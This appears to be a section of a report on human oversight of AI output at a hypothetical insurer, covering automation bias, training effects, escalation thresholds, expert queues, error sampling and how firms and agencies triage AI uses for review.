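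Experience offers some protection against wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

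Novices and veterans performed about equally well when the suggestions were right, but veterans were more than twice as likely to resist wrong ones. Organizations choosing overseers should therefore treat good results in ordinary work with a mostly reliable system as weak evidence that someone would catch its mistakes.

### What phishing training did for a whole workforce

Results from physicians and consultants in study sessions may not apply to other workers on ordinary days. Organizations have much more experience with another kind of brief training in spotting deceptive text, which teaches staff to recognize phishing emails that try to trick them into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months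 in 2023.

The organization sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month and randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The pages were either general or tailored to the email that had fooled the employee, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. Those in the fifth group who clicked saw only an ordinary error message.

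Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The result is statistically solid, but the failure rate depended far more on the email. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, whereas almost 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. If a course improved the insurer's handlers by the same 1.7 points, a handler who reviewed fifty faulty letters would catch about one more of them.

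The medical centre also required yearly security training, which covered phishing at length. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. Because this compares only how recently people had trained, it doesn't rule out a lasting effect of training, but a benefit that faded with time should have shown up.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds. Ho and colleagues think this may explain why laboratory studies, whose volunteers sit through the material, tend to report larger benefits. People who completed an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of failing later, while each completed plain-text session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Neither figure comes from random assignment, because employees chose whether to finish,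 and only those who kept clicking could complete several sessions. Still, the difference between the formats suggests that the interactive exercise taught something. If the lower odds only reflected the diligence of people who finish training, those who finished plain-text sessions should have done better too.

In an earlier trial that Ho and colleagues discuss, trained employees did no better than those who only got emails warning of consequences for future failures. A reminder alone may therefore have had most of the effect of the training.

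AI output differs from phishing in ways that could make training more or less useful. Many phishing emails contain telltale signs, such as an odd sender's address, but an invented exclusion may contain none, so the handler has to compare the letter with the policy. On the other hand, handlers are supposed to read the assistant's letters carefully, while a nurse opening email is thinking about something else. The phishing trial also counted only clicks, so it doesn't show how often staff wrongly distrusted genuine emails.

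### When errors become rare

Unlike most experiments on AI advice, the phishing trial resembles office work in how rarely the target appeared: a phishing message arrived once a month among many harmless ones. By contrast, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in nearly a third of those after the first ten. Psychologists have known for two decades that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

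In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people gave up searching sooner after many displays with nothing to find.

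Nobody should assume that reading letters produces the same numbers as searching a screen, but they make it possible to work through an example. Suppose handlers missed faults at exactly these rates:

| Faulty letters per 1,000 | Share missed | Faulty letters caught | Faulty letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

A better assistant still means fewer faulty letters reach customers, but that number falls by a smaller percentage than the assistant's error rate. Between the second row and the third, faults fall by 90% but missed faults fall by only 81%. In the third row, the assistant is right 99% of the time, which would still mean 180 missed faults a day across the insurer's 60,000 daily outputs.

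A fall in reported faults is therefore hard to interpret. If handlers used to report 84 faults per 1,000 letters and now report 7, the company can't tell from its records how much of the drop comes from better output and how much from less careful reading. The remaining faults may also be harder to see, if developers fixed the obvious ones first. Less careful reading and harder-to-see faults would both lower r as the system improved, so the company would need to measure r again.

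The company could measure this by slipping letters with known faults into the handlers' normal work at a realistic rate, and stopping those letters before they reach customers. If one letter in a hundred were faulty, a handler dealing with 15 letters a day would see about three faulty ones a month, so the company would have to pool results across many handlers. A test session in which every second letter is wrong would be quicker, but would probably make handlers seem better at spotting faults than they are.

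### Where training and knowledge helped

Some studies did find that people with more training coped better with AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop on AI literacy changed how students managed their use of an LLM during a science task. Their self-ratings barely changed and predicted neither their behaviour nor their final performance, so a survey before and after the workshop would have missed most of the benefit. Together with the *GLAT* results, this suggests that some AI skills are real and teachable, even if self-ratings measure them poorly.

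Knowledge of the subject has produced the largest differences. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates. The odds of showing automation bias were about a tenth as high for residents with more training as for those with less (an odds ratio of 0.09). The study had only 20 residents, who read descriptions instead of real images, so the true effect could be much smaller. But the result agrees in direction with the mammogram experiment and with the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that non-specialists and juniors more often agree with wrong AI advice.

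A company cannot teach years of radiology experience in an afternoon course. This is partly good news for the insurer, because its experienced claims handlers already have the relevant knowledge. But moving the work to cheaper staff who know less about policies would remove a protection that AI training could not replace.

Yet the consultants had the knowledge, and most of those who were misled didn't use it. Candelon and colleagues report that participants in that experiment did 23% worse on the brand task with GPT-4, and even the strongest performers did 17% worse. Subject knowledge helps only if people apply it to the output, which takes time and some independent basis for comparison. A handler can open the policy and look for the exclusion in a minute, but a consultant who wanted to check GPT-4's choice of brand had to redo much of the analysis the tool was meant to save.

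What people practise also seems to matter. In the interactive phishing exercise, employees examined an example email for warning signs. The consultants' overview also included practice, but mainly in using GPT-4 effectively. For the insurer, the closest equivalent to the phishing exercise would be to give handlers real letters from their own product line, some with faults. Handlers would look for the faults with the policy text open, then see which ones they missed. No trial discussed here has tested exactly that on office staff, so the company should compare a trained group with an untrained one before paying for all 4,000. Another option is to change the screen, for example by adding warning signals, which *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested on 72 AI-trained physicians.

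Even users who can spot errors need a reason to check for them. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found widespread use of AI but weak habits of checking its output. The answers are self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate how careful they are. A handler with an hourly target for letters sent is also tempted to skip checks, and training will do little to relieve that pressure.

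A company can therefore reasonably rely on trained users to catch faults they can quickly check against something they know or have in front of them. It should not rely on them to catch errors in conclusions that would take an hour to reconstruct, however many warnings they have heard. Experts should examine a sample of those conclusions, including ones that nobody flagged.

### What EU law asks of staff

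The EU's AI Act deals with staff competence in three places. Article 4, in the text adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy among the staff who work with them. It applies to all AI systems, and companies must take into account what staff already know and the context of use. It doesn't require a set number of training hours or a test.

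Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

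The experiments bear most directly on Article 26. A certificate from a 20-hour course would be reasonable evidence of training, but the physicians in Pakistan had completed such a course and still did worse when the advice was wrong. An organization that wants evidence of competence needs to know how many faults its overseers catch on the job. A warning can likewise make overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 puts it, but the consultants had been warned and still made mistakes.

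The 2026 amendments to the Act grew out of a proposal that the European Commission published in November 2025. The Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies in Article 4 with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The proposal kept the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

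## When to escalate, and how much the experts can absorb

A claims handler who doubts an AI output must decide whether to pass the case to an expert. The escalation threshold is how suspicious a case must look before a user does this. Workers in Garicano's model don't need a threshold because they always know when they are stuck, but real users are often unsure. If users lower the threshold, more real faults reach the experts, along with many more false alarms.

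### Setting the threshold

Suppose the insurer's AI also drafts 100,000 claim decisions a month, and 1% of them are seriously wrong. The 500 claims handlers who check the drafts flag 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. The experts then get 5,550 flags, of which 600 (11%) are correct, while 400 wrong decisions go through unflagged. Reviewing the flags at 20 minutes each takes 1,850 hours of expert time a month.

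The handlers could flag more or fewer cases without getting any better at telling wrong decisions from sound ones. The table shows the results under a standard model of signal detection, in which sound and wrong cases arouse varying degrees of suspicion that follow two overlapping bell curves:

| Sound decisions flagged | Wrong decisions flagged | Flags a month | Share of flags that are real | Wrong decisions missed | Expert hours |
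|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 1,320 | 25% | 670 | 440 |
| 5% | 60% | 5,550 | 11% | 400 | 1,850 |
| 10% | 73% | 10,630 | 7% | 270 | 3,543 |
| 20% | 85% | 20,650 | 4% | 150 | 6,883 |

Each additional wrong decision takes more expert time to catch as the threshold falls. When the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, each one takes about five expert hours. That increases to 13 hours when the rate rises from 5% to 10%, and to 28 hours from 10% to 20%.

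An expert who costs $200,000 a year and has 150 hours a month for flags costs about $37 per 20-minute check. Escalating a case is worthwhile if the chance that the decision is wrong, multiplied by the cost of letting a wrong decision through, exceeds $37. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000 on average, handlers should escalate any case with more than a 3.7% chance of being wrong. In the model behind the table, a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold almost exactly there. If a wrong decision costs $5,000, the right threshold is close to the one in the last row.

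Nobody can tell a 3% chance of error from a 5% chance by reading a draft, so the insurer has to turn the threshold into instructions that handlers can follow. For example, they could escalate every refusal that cites an exclusion they can't find in the policy. The insurer can also set different rules for different claims, since wrongly refusing to pay for an operation does more harm than wrongly refusing to pay for a phone screen.

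### When the AI improves

If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1% and the handlers keep the same habits, they will still send 5,055 flags a month, of which only 60 (1.2%) point to real faults. Wrong decisions fall by 90%, but the experts' workload falls by only 9% because nearly all the flags come from sound decisions. The experts spend 28 hours for each real fault among the flags, up from about three.

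For 11% of flags to still be real errors, the handlers would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. The threshold would also have to rise under the cost rule, because a case that used to have a 3.7% chance of being wrong now has about a 0.4% chance. Under the same model, the cheapest threshold would produce about 220 flags a month and catch only 17 of the 100 wrong decisions. That may be acceptable for errors that cost $1,000 each, but not for an occasional error that costs $100,000.

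Handlers may start flagging less without being told to, since people look less carefully when faults are rare. But handlers who stop reading closely will also miss some of the serious faults that they would still send to the experts under a deliberately higher threshold.

### How long flags wait

The simplest queueing model has one expert, flags that arrive at random, and checks that vary randomly in length. If ρ is the share of the expert's time that the flags take up, the average wait before the expert starts on a flag is

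ρ/(1 − ρ) × the average time per check

At 80% utilization, a flag waits as long as four checks take, or 80 minutes if each check takes 20 minutes. At 95%, it waits as long as 19 checks take, or more than six hours. The wait rises steeply because an expert who is busy 95% of the time has only 5% left to work off a backlog.

The insurer's twelve experts have 1,800 hours a month for 1,850 hours of work, so their backlog grows by 150 flags every month. With a thirteenth expert, they would be busy 95% of the time. If each of the thirteen handles a separate line of insurance, the average wait will still be about six hours. If any of them can take any flag, the average wait drops to about 24 minutes, because a flag has to wait only when all thirteen are busy. With sixteen separate specialists, the average wait would still be over an hour, so teaching the experts each other's lines may shorten waits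 more than hiring three more.

All these figures are based on a steady flow of flags. But if a software update breaks the policy lookup, hundreds of handlers may report it the same morning.

### What people do when the queue grows

People change their thresholds under pressure, and the best measurements of this come from hospitals. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2017) used seven years of records from the emergency department of a British hospital, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. For each standard deviation increase in crowding, avoidable admissions rose by 7.7% and wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, though the second result is less certain. The doctors seem to have guarded against the more dangerous mistake by admitting more patients, which added to the demand for beds when the department was already busy.

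Staff tend to do the opposite when the specialist unit is full. Earlier studies that the same researchers cite found that staff in full intensive care units turned patients away and discharged others early, and more patients had to be readmitted. Overworked claims handlers might therefore flag too much, and overworked experts might close flags too quickly.

*Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) used data on 16,355 births to compare midwives' decisions in very quiet and very busy periods. Midwives can call in a doctor when a birth becomes difficult, and in busy periods they were about 14% more likely to refer mothers with complex needs. In those periods, mothers with simpler needs were about 29% less likely to get an epidural, which takes up a lot of staff time. A busy handler might likewise pass on the difficult claims and check the easy ones less thoroughly.

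The emergency department also had a second stage for doubtful cases. Doctors who couldn't decide within the usual four hours could send a patient to a unit where an experienced colleague had up to 24 hours to watch and test them. For every 1,000 patients who went through it, the unit prevented an estimated 93 avoidable admissions and 12 wrongful discharges. The researchers calculated that moving its staff and beds back to the front line would have helped less. This is some support for having local leads between handlers and central experts, but the leads would need time to investigate, because rereading the same draft would only add another wait.

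### Alert overload in security operations centers

Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computer systems for attacks, have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 sorts the alerts that software generates, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats. In one large center, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, a far lower share than among the insurer's flags.

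Many alerts are benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts have to check the local context before dismissing one, and a closed alert may get no further review. A tier 1 analyst who wrongly dismisses an attack may therefore be the last person to look at it.

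Three reports, all commissioned or sponsored by vendors, estimate that between 28% and 63% of alerts go uninvestigated. The lowest figure comes from Prophet Security's survey of 250 security professionals, reported in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). In the same survey, 60% said an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) puts the share of uninvestigated alerts at nearly half.

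The highest figure comes from a Ponemon Institute study summarized in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). The average organization in the study had seven people to manage 4,330 alerts a day, and they investigated 37%. That is almost 230 investigated alerts per person, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour day. Analysts in the *SherAgent* (2026) user study needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert. Unless software did most of the work, the seven people can only have glanced at many of the alerts they "investigated". The SANS Institute calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would take nearly 94 full-time analysts, even at ten minutes each.

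According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who can't keep up suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. The insurer's experts might similarly start closing every flag about travel insurance unread because the last fifty were false. But past alerts are an unreliable guide to new ones. *SherAgent* reports that over half of the alerts in a sample of 596 were of a kind the center had not seen before.

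Overload also affects the alerts that analysts do read. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms common. At the insurer, the low-prevalence effect can therefore affect both handlers, who read mostly sound drafts, and experts, who read mostly false flags. The calculations above assume that experts recognize every real fault they receive, which is less plausible when only 1.2% of flags are real.

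The comparison with security centers has limits. Changing the habits of 500 people would take the insurer longer than the afternoon engineers need to change a detection rule. But a handler's flag should be quicker to check than a raw alert, because the handler has already read the claim and can say in a sentence what looks wrong.

### Pay and performance targets

The standard model of when to escalate comes from Shumsky and Pinker's *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003). A gatekeeper diagnoses a customer's problem, then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed when the problem is more complex. Shumsky and Pinker work out how many customers the gatekeeper should refer, given what the gatekeeper and the specialist each cost.

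In a simplified version, let p be the gatekeeper's chance of success, g the cost of trying, s the cost of the specialist, and m the additional harm from a failed attempt, after which the specialist takes over. Referring the customer costs s, while trying first costs g + (1 − p)(s + m) on average. Trying is cheaper when

p > (g + m)/(s + m)

With g = $5, s = $37 and m = $20, the gatekeeper should try whenever the chance of success is above 44%. If a failed attempt does $500 of harm instead, the chance has to be above 94%. A handler who wrongly approves an AI draft usually never learns of the mistake, so no specialist takes over and the harm includes everything that follows from the wrong decision. This is a reason to escalate more readily than a help desk would.

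Only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem was and how good he or she is at solving it, so the firm can reward only what it can count. Shumsky and Pinker show that bonuses based solely on referral rates don't always lead to the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay a bonus for the number of customers served. If gatekeepers differ in skill, the firm can offer two contracts and let them choose, or design a single contract that leads both more and less skilled gatekeepers to make the right decisions.

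If the insurer tells every handler to flag no more than 5% of drafts, they can comply by flagging the wrong 5%. The limit will also be too loose for some handlers and too tight for others. An hourly target for finished claims can distort the threshold too. Handlers will flag too little if the time they spend writing up flags doesn't count towards the target, and may flag too much if a flagged claim counts as finished, because flagging is then an easy way to get rid of difficult claims.

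Agents at an American bank's call center could solve customers' problems themselves or transfer them to an expert. The call center tried to change how agents made this choice with a new scorecard, which affected their bonuses and shifts. For one common type of request, individual agents' transfer rates had ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) reports that the median fell from 13.6% to 8.9% in the six months after the change, though rates among the agents who transferred most did not fall in the same way. The bank had no comparison group, and fewer transfers are an improvement only if the agents solved the problems they kept.

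Hathaway and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 273 people earned 100 points for each request they solved. If a first attempt failed, they could spend more time on the request or transfer it. Some of them lost 10 points for each transfer, and this group transferred less often than the penalty justified, by about 14 percentage points when the two choices were worth the same. In a second experiment, people transferred more when other customers were waiting, as they should have, and showed no consistent bias.

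So even a small penalty for escalating could suppress more flags than a manager intends. An expert's annoyance at earlier flags may deter a handler as much as a financial penalty would. But the participants knew the odds and their mistakes harmed nobody, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real claims department.

Experts can also have targets that discourage careful work. In 2026, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported a similar complaint that response times and processing rates in security operations centers measure how busy operators are but not how much they reduce risk. An insurer that rewards experts for flags closed per day will probably get more closed flags, but not necessarily more careful reviews.

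Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005), in *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*, added staffing and waiting costs to the model. They found that when waiting is expensive, customers should go straight to an expert unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled. At the insurer, this might apply to requests to approve urgent medical treatment.

### Estimating what nobody flagged

As with the assistant's letters, flags alone can't show how many wrong decisions the insurer misses. The 600 confirmed faults could come from 1,000 wrong decisions at a detection rate of 60%, or from 6,000 at 10%. Complaints reveal some of the missed ones, but customers who get too much money seldom complain.

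According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, U.S. Bank capped the number of money-laundering alerts based on how many staff it had to review them. When it tested some of the transactions outside those limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and in some tests as many as 80%. The employees responsible asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank ended the tests instead. In 2018 its parent company accepted a penalty of $528 million. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

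The insurer's experts can estimate the misses by checking a random sample of unflagged decisions. Of the 94,450 in the example, 400 are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 contains about four. If the experts find exactly four, the best estimate is about 380 misses a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to 970. The handlers' detection rate could be from 38% to 85%. Checking the sample takes 333 hours, which is more time than two experts can work in a month.

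Sampling 1,000 decisions every month for a year would turn up about 51 misses and narrow the margin of error to roughly 27% either way, if neither the AI nor the handlers changed much. At an error rate of 0.1%, two out of three monthly samples would contain no misses. From a sample with no misses, the insurer could rule out only a total above about 280 misses a month.

These estimates also assume that the experts spot every fault in the sample. Laboratories that screen Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer have found this assumption badly wrong. Technicians pass abnormal slides to a pathologist, and *Informatics applied to cytology* says that standard quality control includes a second look at 10% of the slides they judged normal, or at those from high-risk patients. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, note that most American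 laboratories using such rechecks reported detection rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies found rates of about 80%. The gap arose mainly because the recheck caught only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first technician had missed. If the insurer's experts were no better, they would typically find one of the four faults in the sample and put the handlers' detection rate at over 80%.

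Renshaw and colleagues recommend doing the extra check before the full examination. One technician looks at each slide for about a minute and records a verdict, then another examines it fully without knowing that verdict. The laboratory counts the abnormal slides that the full examination caught and the quick look missed, and can use that count to correct its estimate. A laboratory in Montreal did this with 51,792 slides and estimated its detection rate at 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next. Individual technicians' rates ranged from 64% to 100%.

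The insurer could have experts review a random sample of drafts before the handlers see them. But with only ten wrong decisions per 1,000 drafts, it would take many months to learn how reliable the experts were. Planting known faults in the sample would be quicker, much as *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting artificial attacks to test security analysts. With either method, the estimate will still be too low if experts and handlers both accept the same persuasive but wrong reasoning.

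An unusually low flag rate is a reason for the insurer to check a handler's work, but tracking flag rates can't replace that check. In the Montreal laboratory's first period, technicians who called more slides abnormal also tended to detect more of the abnormal ones (a correlation of 0.83). In the second period, when performance was slightly better, the correlation was only 0.28.

Sampling risky cases usually uncovers more faults. In *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), a survey of laboratories, 78.5% prioritized checking patients with an untreated abnormal result in the previous year. But the insurer can't apply the error rate among its riskiest claims to the rest. It also needs some random checks to measure misses, even if it spends most of its checking time on the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

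### Where to spend the next dollar

Another expert costs the insurer about $16,700 a month. For the same money, it could spend $400 a year on training each of its 500 handlers, or pay for 450 random checks a month. The table compares what each option would achieve, assuming the insurer releases any flagged decisions the experts don't get to, and the experts have time for any extra flags that training produces.

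| Use of $16,700 a month | Additional wrong decisions caught a month | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| An eleventh expert | 49 | $340 |
| A thirteenth expert | 16 | $1,030 |
| Training that raises detection by 5 points | 50 | $330 |
| Training that raises detection by 1.7 points | 17 | $980 |
| 450 random checks of unflagged decisions | 2 | $8,700 |

Adding an expert is the best choice when real flags are going unread. With ten experts, the insurer would leave more than 1,000 flags a month unread, and an eleventh could deal with 450 of them. A thirteenth would clear the last 150 and catch barely enough faults to cover the expert's cost, though shorter waits may also justify the expense. A fourteenth would catch more faults only if handlers lowered their threshold for flagging, and each extra fault would cost more to catch than the $1,000 it saves.

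Training is best when the experts can keep up but handlers miss many faults they could have recognized. The 1.7 points in the table are the improvement from the phishing training at UC San Diego Health. The same improvement here would do about as much good as the thirteenth expert. Nobody knows whether spending $400 per handler would achieve that improvement, or one of five points. A trial on some of the handlers should measure false alarms as well as detection, because a course that only makes people more suspicious will raise both. If training cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4% without lowering detection, it would free 330 expert hours a month, worth more than two experts' pay.

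Random checks are an expensive way to catch individual errors, but they are the best use of money when the insurer doesn't know how many errors it misses, because without an estimate it can't tell whether the handlers need training. Catching one error can also be worth far more than $1,000 if it exposes a fault that the AI has repeated in hundreds of other decisions. The insurer should pay for a first round of sampling before it commits to a training course for everyone, and sample more heavily again after any major change to the AI.

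## Deciding which AI uses the experts see

Flags and random checks only cover AI tools that the experts know about, so organizations need an earlier step, called intake, where they register each proposed AI use and decide how much expert review it gets. Experts don't have time to study every proposal in depth, so intake usually starts with a questionnaire. The staff who want the tool usually fill it in.

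### From proposal to review

Suppose the insurer's motor claims team wants an AI agent to settle claims for cracked windscreens. The team first describes what the agent will do, who will work with it, which records it will read, and which manager will answer for it. The company then adds this use to its inventory, a list of all its AI uses.

Next, the team answers questions about the agent. Can it make payments or only recommend them? Does it read medical records? Can a customer get a wrong decision reversed? Fixed rules turn the answers into a risk rating, which determines the kind of review. If the rating is low, a local lead checks that the answers are complete and attaches standard conditions, such as a ban on entering medical data. If it is high, the central experts test the agent on past claims, and independent reviewers may examine the tests. The experts can approve the agent, refuse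 it, or set limits, such as no payment above $500 without a handler's approval.

The questionnaire can save experts a lot of time. If the insurer gets 300 proposals a year and a full review takes 30 hours, reviewing all of them would take 9,000 hours, or about a year's work for five experts. If the questionnaire sends only 30 proposals to full review, the reviews would take 900 hours, or about half of one expert's year.

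But those savings depend on answers from people who want approval and often know little about AI. The motor team may say that the agent only recommends payments, because that is what the supplier showed them, even though the account IT set up for it can also release payments. Or the team may know that a full review takes six weeks, and so describe a handler's quick glance as "human review". In Garicano's model, workers ask for help when they are stuck, but a team with a risky proposal may not feel stuck.

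### Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft tries to limit how much judgement the questionnaire requires. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few fact-based questions, and an automated process directs the employees to the requirements that apply. The company has also added quality control to check that the assessments suit the product.

Microsoft staff must report the most serious cases, called "sensitive uses", to the central Office of Responsible AI, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A use counts as sensitive if it could foreseeably affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that prioritizes access to healthcare would qualify.

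Microsoft's "responsible AI champions" work inside product groups, much like local leads, alongside leaders in each division. A council of corporate vice presidents oversees the program. When Microsoft buys an AI application from another company, the team deploying it checks whether the use is sensitive or restricted. Restricted uses can't go ahead, and sensitive ones go to review. The team also records the application's intended uses and known limits in an internal registry.

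Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses. It has handled over 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers.

These figures cover the cases that reached reviewers. Microsoft's account doesn't include how many sensitive uses the questions missed or how often quality control changed a rating. It also doesn't break the cases down by outcome, so the 450 reviews could have led to 450 substantial redesigns or mostly to approvals with minor conditions.

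IBM relies more on trained people in its business units. IBM says its "focal points" are the first contact for AI concerns in each unit, and that they assess uses, reduce risks and escalate cases to its central AI Ethics Board when necessary. The board is now called the IBM Responsible Technology Board, and IBM (2024) describes assessing proposed uses as one of its main workstreams.

The review covers who the end user is, whether the use violates anyone's rights, and whether it complies with privacy law, according to IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*. Staff can also consult earlier cases and a list of uses that need the board's approval. A list like this saves focal points from judging familiar cases again, but it doesn't help with uses nobody thought to include.

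A focal point probably understands AI risks better than the team proposing a tool, but still works for the unit that wants it. To find cases focal points should have escalated but didn't, someone outside the unit would have to re-rate a sample of proposals without seeing the first ratings.

### Rating by consequences

Even honest answers won't help if the questions are about the wrong things. A company might send its most advanced AI to the experts and let simpler tools through. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) pointed out in its November 2026 framework for examiners that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts. At the insurer, the windscreen agent might follow a dozen fixed rules and still pay hundreds of wrong claims before anyone notices, whereas someone will normally read an internal draft before acting on it.

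Besides the OCC's three criteria of consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight, Morrison Foerster's summary lists more specific factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are, and what the system has permission to do.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) follows a recent executive order in using "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and advancing capabilities. The term therefore covers ordinary AI tools that banks already use, so the title is misleading for anyone who associates it with machines far more capable than humans.

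The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and sets no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. Banks can still use it to get an idea of what examiners may ask about.

Of the OCC's three criteria, human oversight is the easiest for an applicant to overstate. If a promise that "a handler reviews every decision" lowers the rating, every team has a reason to make it. Yet many of the consultants and physicians in the experiments on AI advice accepted wrong answers even after training. The insurer should therefore ask for evidence that someone else can check:

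| Question | Reassuring answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the tool act by itself? | "It only makes recommendations" | The permissions on its account |
| Does a person decide each case? | "A handler reviews everything" | Time spent per case, and planted errors caught |
| Does it use sensitive data? | "It only reads claims files" | A list of the databases it can open |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | "Customers can appeal" | How long a correction takes and who has to ask for it |

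The company usually won't have evidence on human review before launch. Until a pilot provides it, the company can rate the AI use as if there were no human review.

### Federal agencies rating their own AI

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, following the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Each agency decides which of its uses are "high-impact", meaning they could significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each deployed high-impact use, the agency must answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals, which it can avoid by choosing a lower rating.

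Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop also noted substantial variation between agencies. This variation alone doesn't show that any ratings are wrong, because a department that treats patients will naturally have more high-impact uses than one that mainly collects statistics.

Changes in how agencies rate the same use are more revealing. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries from the 2024 and 2025 lists. Agencies had rated 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, they rated 228 of these as high-impact, but not the other 44, about one in six.

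Agencies moved 16 of those 44 uses to a category for uses that seem high-impact but, in the agency's view, aren't. They had to justify this in writing. They moved the other 28 to the ordinary lower category, which required no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

The written justifications were often generic. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among the 109 justifications in the "seems high-impact but isn't" category. The Department of Justice used one sentence for all 32 of its entries, stating that the tool "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" with significant effects. The rating of one of these tools, LexisNexis Accurint, fell even though the description of its outputs was the same in both years.

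Agencies also rated similar tools differently. The Federal Bureau of Prisons and the Office of Justice Programs each listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but only the Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact. Unless the two offices use the scores very differently, at least one rating is wrong.

Some of the 44 changes may have corrected ratings that were too high in 2024, and OMB had merged its separate categories for rights and safety in the meantime. Das and colleagues read the agencies' public descriptions and did not observe the tools in use, so they can't say how many ratings were wrong. But if agencies can lower a rating without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether they are correcting a mistake or avoiding questions.

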